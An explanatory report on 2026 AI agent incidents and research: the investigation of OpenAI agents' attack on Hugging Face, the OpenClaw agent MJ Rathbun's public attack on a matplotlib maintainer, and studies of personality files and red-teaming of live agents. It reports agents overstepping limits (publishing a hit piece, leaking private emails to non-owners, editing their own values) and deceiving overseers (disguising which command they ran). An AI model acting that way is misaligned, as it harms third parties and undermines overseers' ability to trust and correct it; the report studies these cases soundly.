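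OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July. It published a technical report on 26 August, after bringing in advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the report left out the specific prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's July account, which included code and evidence from its systems.

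METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a separate report on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of their access. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

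OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a much larger set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in the first set. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

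The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far more than three people could read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR caught errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had lied.

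In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it appear that it was running one command when it was running another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they accepted that they could have missed better-concealed ones. Full access to a developer's records therefore did not remove the risk of tampering.

### Possession and permission

An OpenClaw owner can open any file on her own machine whenever she likes and investigate any question she has about it. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and OpenAI decided what they could see. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary of the work, says that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit. Their report therefore supports OpenAI's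 account only on points that both cover.

Needing a company's permission can also influence what investigators write. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders. It says these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An owner examining her own agent doesn't have these concerns, though she may have her own reasons to avoid an embarrassing answer.

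METR and Redwood could read the models' raw reasoning, which an OpenClaw owner normally can't do. An owner who uses Claude or Gemini receives only a summary of it. She has a right to what is on her own machine, but she would need the provider's permission to see the rest.

Anyone other than the owner needs her permission to inspect her instance, and she could edit the files before sharing them. The logs of the agent that attacked a maintainer of the matplotlib software library, for example, are not public. Outsiders can install the same version of OpenClaw without asking, as Gruber and Hilgert did, and learn what genuine records look like. This helps them judge any files the owner shares. They could not run their own copy of the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released it.

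Some people want inspection to be legally enforceable, so that it doesn't depend on a company's consent. Fortune (2026) reports that the American congressman Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of similar incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that experts have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. The Decoder describes a milder proposal from METR, under which companies would log such incidents and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. These proposals suit a developer that keeps its agents' records in one place. With OpenClaw, an investigator would first have to find out who owned the instance, and by then the files might be gone.

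## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, after he declined code it had submitted to the library. The agent worked publicly on GitHub and its own blog, so anyone can follow most of what it did. Its logs are not public, and without them nobody can prove whether its owner ordered the attack.

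### A small speed-up, declined

The dispute began with a minor inefficiency in matplotlib, which in several places joined lists of numbers into a table with a function that interleaves their values in memory. It is faster to use another function, which copies each list in one piece and then presents the table with its rows and columns swapped. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he found this improvement himself, measured it and wrote it up, which took longer than changing the code would have. He deliberately left the code unchanged because the task was a "good first issue", an easy job set aside for newcomers to learn how to contribute.

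On 10 February, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a solution. According to the agent's post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the slow function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated checks failed almost immediately, because the two functions are interchangeable only for data of certain shapes. The agent then reduced the change to three places. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the request, shows that the agent took its headline figure, a 36% speed-up, from Shambaugh's measurements in the original write-up.

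Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. Matplotlib's general policy also required a human in the loop for new code. Willison (2026) thought the request was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, of the kind associated with OpenClaw.

The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work. Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, lists the search commands and argues that Shambaugh was hypocritical to reject a 36% performance improvement when at least seven of his own had been accepted, including one of 25%. The agent made this argument in a post of about 1,100 words with his name in the title, and attributed his decision to ego and insecurity. It published the post on its website and linked to it from the closed request, adding, as Willison records, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting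 matplotlib."

*Two Hours of War* followed as a sort of campaign report. Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and its plans include documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". In a post about the failed script, dated one day earlier, the agent had been modest and critical of its own work.

The complaint had some basis, since Shambaugh closed the request without a technical review. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the same code from a person. But a person could have learned something from the rejection, which is why the task had been set aside.

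The agent published an apology within three days of the original request, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account or the full exchange on GitHub. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

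About six days after the attack, the agent's owner came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

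### An agent told not to ask

The owner described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to the owner's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces at length, the agent ran in a sandbox on a virtual machine and had its own accounts. This protected the owner's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything on the internet.

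The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider that saw only parts of the agent's work would have had little reason to refuse its requests. Shambaugh does not identify the model that wrote the attack.

Most of the agent's activity came from scheduled tasks. The owner told it to create and manage recurring reminders for almost everything. The reminders covered checking for mentions on GitHub, finding projects, copying their code, submitting changes and answering comments. The agent also had to blog often about its work, because the owner preferred reading the blog to receiving messages. Its progress reports therefore reached the owner and the public at the same time, and nobody reviewed them first.

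The owner's messages were usually five to ten words long. They included "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew angry replies, the owner wrote "you should act more professional" and, by their own account, did nothing else.

The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In Shambaugh's copy of the statement, one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is almost certainly missing, since the lines before and after this one are denials.

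### The SOUL.md file beside the default

The owner published the agent's SOUL.md. OpenClaw has since revised its default SOUL.md, so a fair comparison uses the default from February 2026. Shambaugh quoted the opening and closing lines of the February version and named three of its "core truths". The table's other rows use later copies of the default, including one from July.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
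|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." (February) | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Helpfulness | "be genuinely helpful" (February) | "Just answer", with a ban on openings such as "Great question" |
| Opinions | "have opinions" (February) | "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging |
| Working alone | "be resourceful before asking" (February) | "Be resourceful", with asking still the last resort |
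| Conflict | No such line | "Don't stand down", "Push back when necessary" and "Call things out" |
| Speech | No such line | "Champion Free Speech", with permission to swear |
| Acting in public | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" (July) | No such line |
| Access to a person's life | Behave like a guest (later copy) | No such line |
| Privacy | Do not leak private material into shared spaces (later copy) | "Don't leak private shit" |
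| Other limits | A short list of boundaries (later copy) | "Don't be an asshole", then "Everything else is fair game" |
| Editing the file | "This file is yours to evolve" (February) | The same line |
| Notice of edits | Tell the user about changes (later copy) | The same request |

The additions mostly concern status and conflict. The default file invites an agent to develop a character, while this one told the agent it was already important and should resist anyone, human or AI, who tried to "bully or intimidate" it. Some of the tone was ordinary for OpenClaw, whose guide encourages owners to make the file blunt.

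The missing caution about asking before external actions is the more relevant of the two, since publishing a blog post is an external action. The other, the guest passage, protects the agent's owner, and Shambaugh was a stranger. Either caution may have entered the default after February, in which case nobody removed it from this file. A comment under Shambaugh's February post, signed by another OpenClaw agent, is weak evidence that the first was already in circulation. It says the agent's SOUL.md requires it to ask before acting externally, but describes this as a deliberate choice made with its owner.

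Even with that caution, the agent might have published. Its owner had repeatedly told it to respond without asking, and a direct, recent order may well influence a model more than a general line in a file.

The file may also differ from the one the agent was using on the night of the attack. The agent published its own copy in a post about its configuration. That copy matches the owner's version except that it lacks the last several lines, including the permission to edit the file. But the owner could post to the same blog, so the two copies are not independent.

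### Whether a file without malice can be to blame

The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary it is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat its safety training with elaborate role play or strings of odd symbols. This file had nothing of the kind. Shambaugh quotes another writer, Theahura, who calls it "a very tame configuration". The file even contained a rule against being an asshole and a preference for "charm over cruelty".

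On this view, SOUL.md explains little, and most of the blame falls on the model or on a person. The view has some merit. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that the agent was simply responding the way people on the internet do. Angry posts about rejected contributions were common long before AI agents, and a model trained on them could produce another even if nothing in SOUL.md encouraged it.

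But a file does not have to be malicious to make an attack more likely. The instruction "Call things out", for example, is followed by a sentence about warning the owner when the owner is about to do something dumb. Such bluntness is useful in a private chat, where the owner can ignore it. This agent also had a GitHub account, a blog and a standing order to write about its work, so it could be just as blunt about a stranger in public.

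"Don't stand down" applied only "if you're right", and the agent had to judge for itself whether it was. It judged badly, treating a task reserved for teaching as an insult to its code and using Shambaugh's own measurement as proof of his hypocrisy. The rule against being an asshole depended on the same judgement, because an agent that sees its post as a defence against discrimination has no obvious reason to think the rule applies. All of these were written rules, and no enforced rule prevented the agent from publishing its draft.

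Shambaugh also argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it on their websites. A reader objected that people would not ask in those terms and would more likely request an emotional response to discrimination. If so, a model with ordinary safety training might not have recognised the request as one to refuse. A single incident cannot show how much SOUL.md contributed, because its effect cannot be separated from that of the model and the owner's messages. Researchers have measured that effect by changing only the file.

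In another case from early 2026, an OpenClaw agent with no combative personality responded to a vague instruction in a surprising way. Its owner told it to explore, and it made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating service. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes the agent as acting on its own initiative and screening matches for him. In Gruber and Hilgert's terms, this falls somewhere between a loose reading of an ambiguous instruction and an action the agent started itself, since few people would expect an instruction to explore to include dating. The profile was milder than the attack on Shambaugh, but it also presented a real person to strangers in words he had not approved.

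### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh puts a 75% probability on the agent having acted without direction or approval, 20% on the owner having directed or approved the attack, and 5% on a human having posed as an agent. The 75% covers two possibilities, that the owner wrote a combative SOUL.md or that the agent made it combative through its own edits. He does not divide the figure between them and suspects that the truth is a mixture.

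These are the judgements of one person, who was the target of the attack and had little reason to be generous to the owner. However, Willison quotes him calling the attack an "autonomous influence operation" in his first post, several days before the owner gave any account of it.

**The agent acted alone (75%).** The best evidence is the timing of the account's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, collected. The account worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. The posts also appeared too fast for one person to have researched and written them by hand, and they contained obviously invented facts.

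The writing style suggests that the agent's posts and the owner's statement had different authors. The posts have many features typical of AI text, while the statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The statement also has curly apostrophes, which suggests that the owner used a word processor, while the posts have straight ones. These differences are good evidence that software wrote the attack, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because a person can prompt an agent in one line and leave no trace in the style of the post.

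Other clues bear more directly on the owner's role. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the owner were using it to troll. The attack also stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was supervising the site. In a later GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its instructions to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting effort on arguments had come only after the incident. The comment supports the owner's account, but Shambaugh advises against relying on it, and the agent also claimed around the same time to have deployed itself.

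If the agent acted alone, it is still unclear who made it combative. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's work. The file also told the agent to notify its owner of any edits. If the owner received no notice, they may have written the lines themselves, and would now have a motive to play that down.

Other lines read like AI text, and the file gave the agent permission to rewrite it. The owner says they do not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. Early on, the agent spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the owner suspects that its files changed there. That would be configuration drift. It could also be state poisoning if another account planted the lines on purpose, but nobody has produced evidence of that. The style of the lines doesn't show who wrote them, since an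 owner can paste in text from a template or ask a chatbot to write it. The agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," so its description doesn't identify the author either.

**The owner directed it (20%).** The owner is anonymous, and nobody can verify their statement or the SOUL.md file that came with it. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. They waited six days before speaking, which does not look much like remorse over an accident. OpenClaw was also attracting so much attention that staging an AI rebellion had obvious appeal. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, which gave at least one person a way to profit, though Shambaugh thinks the coin's creator was more likely an opportunistic outsider.

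One commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the attack was too different in tone from the agent's earlier posts and suspected that a person was using the agent to play a role. The tone did change after the modest post about the failed script, but a maintainer had since rejected the agent's work because it was an AI, and a model's tone can change sharply when its situation does.

**A human posed as the agent (5%).** No agent was known to have done anything like this before, and people do impersonate agents. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. The study seems to be Li (2026), which concludes that the site's most alarming stories, about agents finding religion and declaring hostility to humanity, were overwhelmingly driven by people. The 54% may include people who prompted a real agent, and those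 cases would count towards the 20% here. A hoaxer would have had to behave convincingly like software for 59 hours, so 5% seems, if anything, too high.

Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation hardly matters, because in every version personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is largely true for the person attacked, but the best way to prevent another attack depends on the explanation. Requiring approval before publication would stop an agent acting alone, but not an owner who wants the attack published. If the agent rewrote its own values, the remedy is to lock the file that contains them or make sure somebody reads the changes.

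### What would settle it

In a comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the case, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous "unless we see the prompt". OpenClaw probably saved any such prompt in the agent's session transcripts.

An investigator would start with the session from the night of the attack. If the owner sent no message between when the request was closed and when the post was published, the owner did not direct the attack as it happened. The investigator would still have to read AGENTS.md, the agent's memory and the scheduled tasks, in case they contained an earlier instruction to retaliate against people who turned the agent down. Older sessions could show whether the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself and what it had been reading just before.

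The owner could alter these files before sharing them, but model providers' records could be used to check them. The company whose model wrote the attack would have received the SOUL.md in use at the time and any new instructions from the owner. Because the agent switched between several providers, someone would first have to identify that company, and it may no longer have the data.

Public data can help a little in telling whether a person was prompting the agent. An OpenClaw agent left alone wakes at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default, and a person's prompts break that rhythm. Li's method uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes give about 0.02. Gaps of 2, 70, 8 and 40 minutes have the same average but give about 0.9, which suggests that someone was prompting the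 agent.

Shambaugh has published the account's activity data, so anyone can try this on MJ Rathbun. The result would be hard to interpret, because much of the agent's activity was in reply to other people, and their comments would disturb its rhythm just as an owner's prompts would. Shambaugh found the same problem when he plotted the activity by time of day, and the pattern looked like the habits of American GitHub users.

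Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent for the full history of its SOUL.md. He suggested that they could prove ownership anonymously by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The owner published only one version of the file and could not say where two of its most provocative lines had come from.

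## An experiment on how far a personality file changes behaviour

The MJ Rathbun case left open how much a SOUL.md file affects what an agent does. An experiment can measure this by changing one thing at a time. In May, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University ran such an experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, they found that a personality file can greatly change how an agent writes, but they did not test whether it can make an agent do harm.

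### Thirteen agents on a social network

The control agent used OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four had a different backbone model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md.

All thirteen agents spent a week on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Each was scheduled to run about every 20 minutes, for a total of roughly 400 sessions per agent. In each session, the agent followed the same checklist. It answered replies to its posts, read the 25 newest posts on the site, chose some to comment on, and decided whether to write a post of its own.

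The default files in this April version of OpenClaw included an instruction for the agent to ask before posting in public. The agents posted all week anyway, because the checklist required it. That was reasonable, since the researchers wanted them to post, but it shows how easily a standing instruction can override a general caution.

The researchers did not let any agent edit its own SOUL.md, because they wanted to prevent the kind of drift Shambaugh had described. Their results therefore do not cover changes that agents make to themselves.

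Moltbook works much like Reddit, with separate communities for different subjects. It appeals to researchers because its agents meet thousands of others set up by strangers, unlike agents in a closed simulation. The posts are also easy to collect. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026) gathered 41,300 of them on 5 February, about a tenth of the total at the time, and sorted them into five types of agent. They argue that the privacy limits on data from human networks do not apply to such data.

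But Moltbook is a noisy place to run an experiment. Li's study found that people write or prompt many of the posts, and Wilson and colleagues report that a breach in February exposed about 1.5 million of the keys that agents use to log in. The thirteen agents were on the site during the same week, but each chose which posts to answer, so their conversations differed. An agent that joined an argument would probably disagree more often.

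### What the researchers counted

The study used five measures, all based on the text of the agents' posts and comments:

- Length is the average number of words in a post or comment.
- The question rate is the number of question marks divided by the number of sentences.
- The disagreement rate is the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", divided by the number of sentences.
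- The hedging rate is the number of phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", divided by the number of words.
- Breadth is the number of Moltbook communities in which the agent wrote something.

Anyone can repeat these counts, but they are crude. They include "slow but reliable" as disagreement but leave out "this is nonsense". The hedging rate looks small beside the others because it is a share of words rather than sentences.

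| Agent | What differed from the control | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Hedging | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.93 | 7.81% | 10.84% | 0.255% | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md | 9.30 | 0.00% | 3.20% | 0.000% | 5 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md | 261.47 | 6.17% | 10.59% | 0.334% | 9 |
| Contrarian | SOUL.md | 122.10 | 23.37% | 32.70% | 0.915% | 7 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md | 84.25 | 4.82% | 7.65% | 0.087% | 4 |
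| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.87 | 2.11% | 16.32% | 0.261% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.85 | 1.59% | 20.21% | 0.477% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.60 | 0.00% | 15.37% | 0.337% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.48 | 2.64% | 13.62% | 0.215% | 6 |

The four agents with new personalities mostly wrote in line with their files. Oracle's file includes the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and a ban on questions, and Oracle averaged nine words and asked no questions. Explainer's instructions were to give complete answers with plenty of examples. Contrarian, instructed to look for the blind spot in every popular opinion, used a disagreement phrase about once every three sentences, three times the control's rate.

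Some instructions had less effect. Explainer's file had an instruction to check that people had understood, yet Explainer asked slightly fewer questions than the control. Mirror's file had an instruction to adopt the tone of whoever it was talking to, and its messages were nearly as long as the control's.

The experiment is good evidence that a model will follow style instructions while strangers talk to it. It is less clear how well the effect lasts, because the paper gives averages for the whole week and does not compare the first day with the last.

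### Why a 28-fold range does not settle the matter

The paper's abstract calls personality "the dominant behavioral lever", a claim that rests mainly on output length. Average length varied about 28-fold across the personality files, from 9.30 to 261.47 words, and about 2.3-fold across the models, including the control's model, from 91.93 to 215.87 words. The paper's discussion is more cautious and concludes that no single layer of the configuration dominates everywhere.

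Most of the 28-fold range comes from Oracle. Without it, the range across the personality files shrinks to 3.1-fold. Explainer, the wordiest personality, wrote 2.8 times as much as the control, not far above the 2.3 times for Opus 4.7, the wordiest model. The researchers chose the personalities to differ as much as possible but used ordinary commercial models. With four moderate personalities, the model might have appeared to matter more.

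The model affected how many communities an agent wrote in more than the personality did. The Sonnet and GPT 5.4 agents wrote only in Moltbook's general community, while the control wrote in eight communities and the four personality agents each wrote in four to nine.

Each condition also had only one agent. Two identical agents would not have produced identical averages, and without a second control there is no way to know how much they would have differed. Hundreds of sessions do not solve this, because an agent's sessions are not independent. One long argument early in the week could affect much of what it wrote afterwards. Chance can hardly explain the gap between 9 words and 261, but it could easily explain the gap between Mirror's 84 and the control's 92.

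The agents' wake-up messages also differed. The control and personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the model agents were told only to engage with the platform. The reminder may have strengthened the effect of SOUL.md, and it makes the control a poor comparison for the model agents. But the four model agents shared the same message and the length of their output still varied 2.3-fold, so the model clearly affects length.

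The study tested all the personality files only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another model might follow Oracle's file less strictly.

The main limit in applying these results to the MJ Rathbun case is that they measure style. A message can be abusive or kind whether it has nine words or 261. The model matters a good deal on a measure closer to harm. *ClawSafety* (2026), which tested how well personal agents resist attacks, found that the attacks succeeded between 40.0% and 75.0% of the time, depending on the model.

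### Extra rules in AGENTS.md

The last four agents kept the default SOUL.md and Gemini 2.5 Flash but had new rules at the end of AGENTS.md. The rules gave two of them full autonomy to post freely, take positions and act without waiting for a human. The other two had to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe, and stay silent when in doubt. For one agent of each kind, the researchers also wiped the memory files every session and told the agent to start afresh.

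| Agent | Autonomy | Memory | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Hedging | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Kept | 88.99 | 18.56% | 6.25% | 0.261% | 8 |
| Drifter | High | Wiped | 66.24 | 5.05% | 5.75% | 0.192% | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Kept | 84.50 | 4.95% | 4.84% | 0.214% | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | Wiped | 93.15 | 5.33% | 6.99% | 0.208% | 11 |

The rules affected response length much less than the personality files did. The clearest difference was Maverick's question rate, which was more than three times that of the other three.

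Ghost is the odd case. Its rules told it to prefer short replies and to think carefully before joining new communities, yet it wrote the longest messages of the four and appeared in eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits and so wanders more widely. But Drifter, which also had no memory, wrote in only five communities, fewer than Maverick. Chance is at least as good an explanation. The memory wipe may also have been incomplete, because OpenClaw kept one continuing session for each agent and earlier messages could have remained in the agent's context.

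All four agents disagreed less than the control. The researchers infer that the default AGENTS.md makes an agent more assertive than their modified versions do. However, the modified versions contained the whole default text, and the wake-up message again differed between these agents and the control. It directed these agents to AGENTS.md and the control to SOUL.md, which by default includes permission to disagree. The message could account for much of the difference in disagreement.

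The best test of the cautious rules would be whether Sentinel and Ghost posted less often, but the results tables do not include how many messages each agent posted.

### Seventeen characters with the same facts

In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) tested whether a personality file changes an agent's advice or only its voice. They used 17 characters drawn from film, television, philosophy and music. All of them had the same model, tools and memory settings, and only the character description varied. The researchers gave each one the same 15 prompts, which ranged from factual questions to requests for emotional support.

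Every character answered the factual questions correctly, but their answers varied sharply in tone, humour and completeness. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student volunteered that computers can give a slightly different result because of how they store decimals. The others explained this only when asked a follow-up question.

Advice varied less than tone. When asked about a colleague who kept taking credit for the user's work, a sceptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same words for it. The sceptical one also advised the user to work out whether the colleague was careless or malicious, collect evidence and take it to a manager if necessary. Those additions suited its character and could matter in a real dispute.

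If this holds more widely, Oracle and Explainer may have differed far less in their opinions than in the length of their answers. The evidence is thin, however. Brennan and Cheong put each question to each character only once, so they could not separate the character's effect from ordinary variation in the model's answers. They also asked all the questions in one conversation. The sceptical character noticed that it was being tested and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework".

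### Whether a personality lasts

Brennan and Cheong warn that models can drift back towards their default persona, the helpful assistant that companies train them to be, so that characters on the same model grow more alike. They cite *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), but that study measured drift away from the default. It gave three open-weight models no character and tracked a pattern in their internal activity that separates the default assistant from other personas. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

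*Persistent Personas?* (2025) supports the warning better. It found that models assigned a character became less faithful to it over a long dialogue, and that their personality test scores moved closer to those of the same model with no character. The dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so the character description was presumably still in context. OpenClaw reloads SOUL.md on every turn, but that may not be enough to prevent this.

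An agent that edits its own SOUL.md raises a different problem, because it can follow the file perfectly and still end up far from what its owner wrote. Wilson and colleagues leave this to future work, and nobody appears to have published a study that tracks such edits in live OpenClaw agents.

The nearest substitute for such an experiment is a simulation by Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*. They put 25 agents in a desert where water was scarce and gave each one a fixed "soul file" and a copy it could revise. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their copies, 27 of them against self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". In the three runs that the paper breaks down by character type, no type had a net loss of limits, and even the ruthless characters gained a few.

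These results are mildly reassuring, but they come from one model and small samples. The prompt showed each agent its old and current descriptions and asked whether it had changed, which may have encouraged edits. The experiment mainly measured the text of the file, and an agent that writes down a new moral limit may not respect it.

In a shorter test, more agents revised their files when they had more chances to reflect. The researchers varied how much an agent had to experience before it could make changes. Five of the 25 agents made changes at the lowest threshold, and one did at the highest. If OpenClaw agents behave similarly, an owner could slow self-editing by scheduling fewer file reviews.

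Restoring an agent's original personality file may not fully undo the effects of changing it. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced a description that made an agent careful with one that made it quick and decisive. The agent then built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, before Tallam restored the original description. Another model scored the agent's answers for decisiveness at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the increase remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

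Tallam concludes that the earlier personality survived in the agent's memory. A simpler explanation is that the memories recorded what users wanted and the agent was still trying to provide it. The experiment did not test whether an agent that had always had the careful description would become more decisive after the same conversations. Either way, an owner who restores an old SOUL.md should also check what the agent has saved in its memory.

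Files can change before an agent starts work. Brennan and Cheong built another system with six characters that searched an archive. After they moved it to new development software, three of the characters had been replaced with three that nobody had specified. An AI assistant in the software had apparently invented the new ones. This is a simple case of configuration drift, and comparing the installed files with the intended ones would reveal it.

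### From style to harm

No published experiment appears to have changed only SOUL.md in live OpenClaw agents and then counted harmful acts. Studies of chat models show that a persona can affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested three models with personas that other researchers had written to get around safety training. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with these personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the same questions alone. The persona's content mattered as well as its distance from the default assistant. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

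Those personas were much more extreme than MJ Rathbun's file, and the models were only answering questions. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studied actions by agents whose files looked harmless. It used simulated agents with OpenClaw's file structure and an automated search for settings that led to a harmful act nobody had requested. The search succeeded for 39.2% of the 1,590 acts tested. An ordinary owner's risk is much lower, because the search was designed to find harmful settings and could try up to 125 variations. When the search changed only one file, the success rate fell to 8.3%, and that file was not always SOUL.md.

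About two-thirds of the successful settings included a change to HEARTBEAT.md, the file that lists an agent's regular checks. Agents working from this file were generally reluctant to contact their owner for confirmation. MJ Rathbun also did most of its work on a schedule, and its owner had told it not to ask.

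## A live trial of agents that several people could influence

In the experiments on personality files, researchers controlled what each file contained. An agent in daily use also receives messages from colleagues, strangers and other agents, and any of them may get it to change its files. In February 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere spent two weeks trying to do this to six live OpenClaw agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 cases from the trial. In some, the agents obeyed people they should have refused, and in others they resisted.

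### Six agents and twenty testers

The project was meant to be a "fun weekend experiment", according to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*. It grew to include 20 AI researchers, all volunteers, who could chat with the agents normally or try to break them.

Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage. It had an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service where its owner and other people could message it. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit every file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions.

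The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chris Wendler, one of the researchers, owned Ash and Flux, and a colleague called Andy owned Doug and Mira.

The agents showed little initiative and rarely set up scheduled tasks unless an owner told them to. Even a simple instruction about answering email took days to get right, because the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered.

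In a revised version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that their set-up departed from OpenClaw's default settings and did not follow its security recommendations. OpenClaw advises owners not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent through channels like Discord, which fits Steinberger's rule of one trusted person per agent. The trial therefore tested a use that the project warns against. But some companies share agents among their staff, and even a personal agent may read email from strangers or, like MJ Rathbun, answer them on GitHub.

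### Obeying people who were not the owner

Natalie Shapira, who led the study, asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to run commands and to list, create and transfer files. They did most of what she asked, even though she did not own either agent and often gave no reason.

Another tester got private emails out of Ash. He complained that Ash had lost his messages, said he was running out of time, and asked for a list of everyone's recent emails so he could find his own. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine unrelated emails. Wendler could have found this exchange in Ash's transcript, but only if he had a reason to look.

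Ash could do all this without any change to its rules, but other requests did change files. Shapira asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each agent created a file about her that grew with every exchange. Neither told Andy, who noticed the growth only because he was measuring storage for the experiment.

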